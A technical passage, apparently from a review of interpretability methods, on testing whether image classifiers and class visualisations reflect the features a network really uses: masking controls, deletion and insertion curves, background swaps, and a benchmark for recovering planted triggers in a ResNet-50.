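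Eleven classes are also too few to show that the 0.04 difference between the generated images and same-class photographs is real. Tagade and Rumbelow report a spread of 0.06 for the generated images and 0.05 for the same-class photographs. If these are standard deviations across classes, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. The 0.13 difference between the generated images and photographs of other classes is about five standard errors, so it is much less likely to be chance.

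*Feature Accentuation* reports a larger test, in which Hamblin and colleagues started from 1,751 correctly classified photographs in 50 classes and raised the score of each photograph's own class. They compared the resulting images' activations with those of other photographs of the class, leaving out each image's starting photograph because that correlation would have been trivially high. The images still correlated better with the other photographs than those photographs did with one another. A strong penalty for departing from the starting photograph improved the match in early layers but worsened it in later ones. With no penalty, the activations became more like those of ordinary visualisations. These results are less surprising than Tagade and Rumbelow's, because the images began as photographs of the right class and the penalty directly preserves activations in an early layer.

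Tagade and Rumbelow also used their images to predict mistakes, which tests more directly whether the images are informative. ResNet-18's visualisation of "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns better when light-skinned people wore them. It correctly classified 72.5% of photographs of light-skinned people in gowns, compared with 60% for darker-skinned people. They aimed for only 50 photographs in each group, so a difference this large could easily be chance. They report that the training photographs show mostly lighter-skinned people, which makes the bias plausible.

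They also predicted that a face would make the network mistake a mortarboard, the flat academic cap, for a gown, because the face was much weaker in the visualisation of "mortarboard" than in that of "academic gown". Accuracy was 92.3% on mortarboards without faces and 70.5% on mortarboards with faces but no gowns, while the average confidence in "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. The two sets contained different photographs, so something other than the face may have contributed to these differences. Even so, the visualisations helped them find a specific mistake that they could not have identified from a single accuracy figure.

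### Running the check on a saliency-guided image

A saliency-guided visualisation raises a further question, which is whether its hidden regions cause the unnatural activations. Comparing masked and unmasked versions can answer it, but masking has effects of its own. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 often changed its prediction even when they removed the least important patches first. Many of the new predictions were classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble the pattern of the mask. Masked photographs are therefore a necessary control:

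1. Hide the unimportant regions of each visualisation, as marked by its saliency map.
2. Do the same to photographs of the class, using their own saliency maps. Hide the same share of each image and fill it in the same way.
3. Measure the path similarity of the unmasked visualisations, the masked visualisations and the masked photographs, always against ordinary photographs that played no part in making the images.

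The masked photographs show how much similarity remains after masking. If their similarity is 0.6, then 0.5 is a good result for a masked visualisation. The table lists interpretations of the results for the middle and later layers, using the masked photographs' similarity as the baseline for masked visualisations.

| Unmasked visualisation | Masked visualisation | Masked photographs | Likely meaning |
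|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | The hidden regions caused most of the unnatural activations, so the masked picture is the better guide |
| Low | Low | High | The visible features themselves cause unnatural activations |
| High | Low | High | The map hid something typical of the class, such as the water around a duck |
| High | High | High | The check finds no sign of an unnatural route |
| High or low | Low | Low | The mask disrupts the activations, so only the unmasked result is usable |

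What fills the hidden region can decide whether the control succeeds. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that grey disrupts a ResNet-50 less than black, but that the edge of the mask still produces strong artificial activations. Their alternative, layer masking, applies the mask inside the network. Before each layer, it extends the visible region slightly by averaging neighbouring values, and after the layer it removes everything that depends only on hidden content. With this method, the network's accuracy stayed above 70% when half of each photograph was hidden in small patches.

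For vision transformers, it is simpler to leave out the hidden patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples where a transformer still gives the right answer this way, while a ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked photograph. With either technique, every correlation, including the two reference levels, should use only the positions that remain visible.

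A generative model could instead fill the hidden regions with realistic content. Sarpong and Commey recommend this because it keeps altered images close to natural ones, whereas a network has to extrapolate when it responds to blanked-out inputs. They note that the generative model then needs checking too. Balasubramanian and Feizi add that the model may put back what the mask removed, for example by redrawing a dog's snout.

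Some methods need a different comparison. Learned opacity leaves no meaningful unmasked image, so the visualisation and the cut-out photographs should both go over the same random backgrounds. Addepalli and colleagues' map steers the ascent without hiding anything, so the natural comparison is with plain ascent using the same starting noise and smoothing. VITAL and DeepInversion already match activation statistics, so high path similarity is weak evidence in their favour, especially in the layers they match.

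A visualisation can have high similarity in all three columns and still show features the network ignores. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If the network responds only to the grass, a visualisation of a realistic cow on grass would cause the same activations as the photographs and pass the check.

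## Testing by removing, keeping and moving features

To find out whether a network recognises a cow by the animal or by the grass around it, an experimenter has to change one and leave the other alone. Removing a feature tests whether the classifier needs it, and keeping only that feature tests whether it is enough. Moving it into a picture of another class tests whether it can change the classifier's prediction. These interventions measure reliance directly, while saliency maps and comparisons of activations only suggest it.

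### Removing features

A deletion curve shows how the confidence in a class falls as a program removes pixels from a photograph, starting with those that a saliency map ranks highest. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred picture and shows how the confidence rises as the program restores the pixels in the same order. *RISE* (2018) proposed both measures, arguing that human judgements of a map cannot establish whether the marked pixels caused the decision. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which is the average confidence over the $d$ steps:

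$$A = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} P_c(I_k),$$

where $I_k$ is the image after $k$ steps. A good map gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion. Suppose one map's order lowers the confidence to 30%, 10%, 5% and 0% as the program removes four equal groups of pixels, while another map's order gives 80%, 60%, 20% and 0%. The areas are 11% and 40%, so the first map is better at finding the pixels that the classifier needs.

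Deletion curves depend on a saliency map to choose the pixels. Singla and Feizi instead had people decide which features belong to the object, and then added noise to those features or to the others. They built the Salient ImageNet dataset as follows:

1. Take an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because the neurons in its second-to-last layer often respond to features that people can recognise.
2. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, select the five neurons that contribute most to the class score on average.
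3. For each neuron, show five crowdworkers the photographs that activate it most, with heat maps and images optimised to activate it further. Ask whether the feature belongs to the main object, a separate object or the background.
4. Collect the 65 training photographs of the class that activate the neuron most, and use its activations as a soft mask over each photograph.

The workers labelled 160 of the 1,160 features as separate objects or background. Singla and Feizi call these features spurious and the others core. These labels describe the scene, whether or not a particular classifier uses the feature. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five features were spurious. The optimised images in step 3 helped where heat maps were ambiguous. For example, one heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the optimised image showed that the neuron responded to the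 wires.

To test a classifier, Singla and Feizi add random noise $z$ in proportion to the mask $m$:

$$I' = I + \sigma (z \odot m).$$

They chose noise because black patches, which do not appear in the training images, can lower accuracy by themselves. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the content remains recognisable.

The network relied on spurious features in other classes besides the drake, which it recognised mainly by the water. In 93 classes, at least one feature was spurious. In 34 of these, the accuracy lost through noise on some spurious feature exceeded the loss through noise on some core feature by at least 20%. This criterion is lenient, since one such pair among the five features is enough. But four standard networks, all from 2019 or earlier, lost about as much accuracy overall from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

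Stronger noise affected some classes more than others. Without noise, the network classified every test image of ostriches and triumphal arches correctly. With $\sigma = 2$ on the spurious regions, accuracy was about 40% for the arches and almost zero for the ostriches. This noise was eight times as strong as in the main test and may disrupt the network by itself, so these figures probably overstate the network's reliance on the surroundings.

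Removing a feature can also understate how much a classifier relies on it. If the classifier can recognise a fish by its fin or by its scales, removing only one of them leaves the prediction unchanged.

### Keeping features

The converse test removes everything except the feature. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels $S$ that satisfy

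$$P_c(I_S) \ge \tau.$$

Here $I_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by the average colour, and $\tau$ is a chosen confidence. Their search repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least. For the larger ImageNet photographs, they used gradients to rank the pixels and masked many at a time.

Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network is confident without any evidence that a person would recognise. Three convolutional designs trained on CIFAR-10 needed, on average, less than 5% of the pixels to reach 99% confidence. Inception v3, an ImageNet network from 2015, needed 9.1% of the image to reach 90%. In a pizza image, those pixels lay mostly on the plate's outline and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

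The table shows results for ResNet20, one of the CIFAR-10 networks. The last column gives the accuracy of four people on 100 images, with subsets drawn from all three designs. The figure for whole images comes from an earlier study.

| Pixels shown | Trained on whole images | Retrained on the same kind of subset | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.5% | – | about 94% |
| Best 5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 19.2% |
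| Random 5% | 10.0% | 50.3% | – |

The best 5% of the pixels are enough for the network to classify an image, but the network may not rely on them when it receives the whole photograph. The search chooses about 51 of 1,024 pixels to suit one network, and their success may depend on how that network happens to respond to masked images. One ResNet18 classified the subsets chosen for it with 94.8% accuracy, but a second, separately trained ResNet18 classified the same subsets with only 25.8% accuracy.

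Carter and colleagues argue that the subsets still contain real class information, because new networks, even ones of a different design, can learn from them. But as in ROAR, the positions of the remaining pixels may reveal the class, because the search uses the first network's prediction to decide which pixels to keep. Training a network on the positions alone, without the colours, would show how large this effect is.

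The choice of search also affects where the pixels lie. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based version found subsets concentrated at the image borders, while the slower version found different ones. Carter and colleagues used the gradient-based version on ImageNet, where the subsets were again concentrated at the borders. Both kinds of subset are sufficient, but this concentration is weak evidence that the network normally relies on the borders.

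Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) build the test into training in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*. They train one network to hide parts of each image with noise and another to classify both the masked and unmasked versions. The masks keep about half of each ImageNet photograph on average, and accuracy is 68.0% with them and 69.8% without. Formby and colleagues point out that such masks show what is sufficient for a prediction, not everything that contributed to it.

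### Moving features

Moving a feature into another picture avoids large blank areas. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this with backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, to make ImageNet-9. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds, taken from another photograph of the same class in the Mixed-Same set and from a randomly chosen class in Mixed-Rand.

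Both sets contain rough edges and traces of the old background, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}.$$

In 2020, the gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for five networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 13 to 22 points for five trained on the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues separately tested whether training on finer classes makes networks rely more on the object, and found that it reduced the gap by only 2.3 points.

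Newer networks still show the effect. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports the same test for vision transformers trained on images and captions. InfoNCE and SigLIP are two ways to train such a network to match each image with its caption.

| Network | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on nine classes, 2020 | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 classes, 2020 | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
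| Transformer trained with InfoNCE, 2026 | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 |
| Transformer trained with SigLIP, 2026 | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 |

The paper's method had the highest accuracy on both sets and the smallest drop in accuracy from the original photographs. But that drop includes damage from cutting and pasting. The method's background gap was 11.3 points, slightly worse than SigLIP's.

Other training methods can reduce the gap much further. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) describes a network that first selects parts of the image, then classifies using only those parts. Its gap was 2.4 points. In the same paper, DINOv2, a vision transformer with more elaborate pre-training, did worse than standard networks trained on ImageNet alone.

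*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) examines classifiers built from diffusion models. A diffusion model normally generates pictures from text, but it can also classify a picture by checking which class description lets it reconstruct the picture with the least error. Changing the background's colour lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy from 91.4% to 76.8%, and changing its texture lowered it to 72.4%. A baseline classifier reached 92.0% and 90.1% under the same changes. The diffusion model adds up the errors over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh a small object.

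Comparisons without a same-class control are harder to interpret. Formby and colleagues pasted ImageNet objects onto ten kinds of scenery. A standard ResNet-18 classified 57.2% of these composite images correctly, compared with 70.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. For example, it labelled a jay on a beach as a sea lion. Some of the 13-point drop may come from the pasting or from differences between the two sets of photographs.

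*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) shows how large the control effect can be. The study uses 23,176 composites in which a bird keeps its position and size while the background changes. For two versions of CLIP, switching to the other type of background moved the margin 1.67 and 1.56 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. For SigLIP, it moved the margin 1.39 times as much. Switching within a type therefore moved the margin 60% to 72% as much as switching type, and without the control this movement would have looked like an effect of the background's type.

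Averaging over random backgrounds can also hide particularly misleading pairings of class and background. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) therefore gives every image of a class the same kind of new background and tests that pairing across many classifiers.

### Are background features discriminative?

A background that several classes share can still help a classifier rule out other classes. In experiments on ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on backgrounds alone, and most reached 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Part of that accuracy came from the size of the covered area, which hints at the size of the object. A network trained only on objects against black got 23% on the background pictures, apparently by using this hint. The rest of the accuracy must come from the backgrounds themselves. Addepalli and colleagues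 called background features clearly not discriminative because many classes may share them, but these results contradict that as a general statement.

Those figures show that backgrounds contain class information, and the background gap shows that networks trained on ordinary photographs use it. In about 35% of the test images, a network trained on the nine classes classified the original photograph correctly but misclassified the object on a random background. Pasting objects onto new backgrounds may have caused some of those errors. Xiao and colleagues also searched for backgrounds that would make the network predict the background's class instead of the object's, and found one for 87.5% of the objects.

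Some datasets do fit Addepalli and colleagues' description. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested networks on photographs of almonds taken under controlled conditions. The networks did equally well with the original background and with plain blue, but reached only about 14% accuracy when the almonds were missing. Classes within a dataset can differ too. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested versions of CLIP on 33,000 images with varied backgrounds, and accuracy dropped sharply for some classes but hardly at all for others. The pattern was broadly similar across versions, although for one class the relative drop was 80% with one version and 20% with another.

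Nobody seems to have run these tests on VGG-F, the network that Addepalli and colleagues visualised. Xiao and colleagues tested 1,000-class networks that were only 12% to 21% accurate on backgrounds alone, so VGG-F may rely on backgrounds less than a nine-class network would. But where a background predicts the class, a method that suppresses it hides a feature the classifier uses.

### A cut-and-paste test for class visualisations

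The same approach can test whether the highlighted part of a class visualisation affects the classifier's choice. The following protocol combines the tests above:

1. Apply a threshold to the saliency map of the visualisation $V$ to get a mask $m$ that is 1 on the highlighted part and 0 elsewhere.
2. Choose host photographs $X$ from other classes, all of which the network classifies correctly. Include the closest rivals of the target class.
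3. Paste the highlighted part onto each host: $m \odot V + (1 - m) \odot X$.
4. Paste the remainder onto each host: $(1 - m) \odot V + m \odot X$.
5. For each of these composites, make a control by pasting a patch of equal area and the same shape, cut from a random photograph of a third class.
6. Measure the target's margin in every image and average over the hosts.

The controls matter because any patch that covers the host's own object lowers the host's class score, which raises the target's margin even if the patch contains nothing relevant. Step 4 is also a deletion test, since it replaces the highlighted part of the visualisation with content from another photograph.

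The following numbers are invented for a visualisation of a tench in which the map highlights the fin and the remainder shows the scaly body and some water.

| Image | Margin of tench |
|---|---|
| Host photograph alone | −6 |
| Host with a random patch shaped like the fin | −5 |
| Host with the fin | +2 |
| Host with a random patch shaped like the remainder | −2 |
| Host with the remainder | +1 |
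| Whole visualisation | +3 |

Removing the fin from the visualisation lowers the margin from 3 to 1, and removing the remainder lowers it to 2. The network still chooses tench both times, so deletion alone would suggest that neither is necessary. Pasting shows that each is sufficient. Relative to their controls, the fin raises the margin by 7 and the remainder raises it by 3. Without the control, the remainder would also seem to raise it by 7.

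If the fin alone gave −3 and the remainder alone −2, the conclusion would be reversed, because removing either part would change the network's choice, but neither part would be enough on its own to produce the original choice. Testing only by pasting would miss that both parts matter together, so both measurements are necessary.

Repeated objects make the result harder to read, because the remainder may contain a second fin. A single-object visualisation avoids this problem.

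The choice of hosts also affects the result. In the earlier fish example, water helps distinguish a tench from a fox but not from a shark, so it is best to report results separately for each host class.

A positive result applies only to the generated fin. To find out whether the network also relies on fins in photographs, the experimenter should repeat the test with fins cut from photographs of tench, using the same hosts and controls, and should also remove the fins from those photographs. If real and generated fins have similar effects, the visualisation shows a feature that the network also relies on in photographs. If only the generated fin has an effect, the network may be responding to a fine pattern that viewers do not notice. If only the real fin has an effect, the visualisation has failed to reproduce whatever the network responds to in it.

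Removing a fin from a photograph leaves a hole to fill. Roder and Schweighofer used a generative model to fill in the background before pasting another object onto it. Xiao and colleagues avoided such models because they may put class information back. They repeated a strip of the surrounding background instead, which looks less natural but adds no new content.

### How these tests can mislead

A network's response to an altered image may reflect the alteration more than the missing feature. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion for this reason. Deletion begins with a real photograph and stays close to it at first, while insertion begins with an artificial image. The same paper found that sharper maps score better on deletion and more spread-out maps score better on insertion. Retraining tests reduce the problem of unfamiliar images, but they measure what a new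 network can learn.

The replacement for the missing pixels also matters. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) describes the standard practice as using zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. Some researchers use random noise instead. Formby and colleagues match the noise to the average and spread of each image's pixel values to keep the altered image closer to ordinary ones. A result that holds for only one replacement is weak evidence about whether the classifier relies on the feature.

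Evidence spread across an object causes a different problem. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd with 99.5% accuracy, then tested maps from Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 images. Deleting the highest-ranked pixels first gave areas of 0.356 and 0.340, compared with 0.225 for deleting pixels in random order. The maps were therefore worse than chance at finding pixels the network needed. On insertion they were slightly better than chance, with areas of 0.932 and 0.925 compared with 0.902.

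Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and shows symptoms all over, so the network can still recognise the disease after losing one compact region. They regard insertion as the more informative measure for such images. That is reasonable, but the insertion score is only slightly better than that of a random order, which already scores 0.902.

The random control may also be unfair. It replaces scattered pixels all over the leaf, which breaks up the leaf's texture, while removal guided by a saliency map starts with a compact area. The network was sensitive to fine disturbances, and its accuracy fell to about 20% under the strongest random noise that Mandal and colleagues tried. Removing randomly placed regions of the same shape as the highlighted ones would be a better comparison.

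Some methods now optimise the test scores directly. Møller and colleagues train a network to rank the pixels of an image so as to maximise the area under the insertion curve. At each training step they choose a random number $k$, keep only the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and compare the classifier's output with its output for the whole image. They also define deletion as removing the lowest-ranked pixels first, which gives the insertion curve in reverse. Optimising that version does not ensure a good score on the usual deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first.

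A high insertion score from such a method shows that the top-ranked pixels are enough for the classifier under the chosen replacement, but it is no longer independent evidence that the map shows what the classifier uses in ordinary photographs. The optimisation may have found pixels that work only because of how the network responds to masked images, as the search for sufficient subsets probably did. Møller and colleagues also report good results on other tests, including one that randomises the classifier's weights, which provide a partial check.

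There may be no single ranking of features that gives the best subset of every size. The best ranking by insertion area does so only if each best subset contains all the smaller ones. For example, an eye may be the most informative single feature, while a fin and scales together are more informative than any pair that includes the eye. A ranking that puts the eye first then cannot give the best pair.

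The masks that Formby and colleagues train may also reveal the class through their shape, because the masking network computes each mask from the whole image. Pasting the visible pixels onto other photographs would help test for this.

### Planted features

Researchers can also plant a feature themselves, as with the digits in BlockMNIST, so that they know which region of each image determines its class. In *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2019) created an8Flower, a set of synthetic flower images. In the six-class version, the classes differ only in the colour of one fixed part. In the twelve-class version, the class depends on both the colour and which part has that colour.

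Oramas and colleagues compared saliency maps with these regions by intersection over union, the area that the map and the region share divided by the total area they cover. They averaged this ratio over a range of thresholds.

| Method | Six classes | Twelve classes |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged activation maps | 16.8% | 16.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.6% | 14.6% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 19.9% | 19.4% |
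| The method of Oramas and colleagues | 22.5% | 23.2% |

All the scores are low, but the maps were not necessarily wrong. A network can recognise a colour from a small area of a petal, and a map that correctly marked only that area would get a low score. The dataset could also test class visualisations. A good visualisation should show the right colour on the right part, and changing other parts of the picture should not affect the margin.

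Casper, Li and colleagues tested synthesised images more directly in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 by adding altered or relabelled images to its training data. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network choose "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin. Four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the network choose "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images, but the objects worked on only 31% to 43%.

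The researchers then used nine methods to synthesise images that might reveal the triggers. Each method produced 100 images per trigger, and participants saw the ten that best met the method's own objective. They picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and another 100 saw the images from all nine, making 1,000 participants in total. The last column of the table gives the overall success rate. The other columns average the published results for the four triggers of each kind.

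| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class visualisation, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Class visualisation, small network that draws the image | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Inner neurons, small network that draws the image | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR, a method for recovering triggers | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
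| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Patch from an adjusted image generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Patch from a retrained image generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE, which searches for natural patches | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Standard class visualisations with the Fourier technique were no better than guessing. Representing the image instead with a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, while maximising the same class score, tripled the success rate. For the smiley face, the rate rose from 12% to 97%. How a method represents the image can therefore matter as much as what it maximises.

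A class visualisation may fail the cut-and-paste test without misrepresenting the network. The bullfrog score rises for real frogs as well as for the smiley-face trigger, so gradient ascent can produce a frog without the smiley face. The adversarial patches and the generator-based patches avoid this problem because they are optimised to pass the test, by making the network choose the target class when they are pasted onto photographs of other things. This objective was not enough by itself, since ordinary adversarial patches did worse than the better class visualisations. The methods that combined it with an image generator or natural patches did best.

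Even those methods were unreliable. The most successful one revealed the sandwich to 99% of participants but the jaguar style to only 1%. No method worked well for styles, which have no location to cut out. Combining all nine sets of images gave the highest success rate, but its advantage over the best single method was not statistically significant.

Casper and colleagues warn that finding planted triggers may be much easier than finding real faults, because planting tends to create unusually strong associations. Their participants also chose from a short list that included the right answer. Someone inspecting a real classifier would have to name the feature without such a list.

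The researchers tested 16 saliency methods separately and gave them an advantage by using images that contained the planted patch. Most still struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector. A visualisation method that depends on such maps could therefore miss a planted feature even when the image contains it. The benchmark does not include Saliency-driven Class Impressions, MACO or VITAL, so it does not show whether saliency guidance would help people find the triggers.
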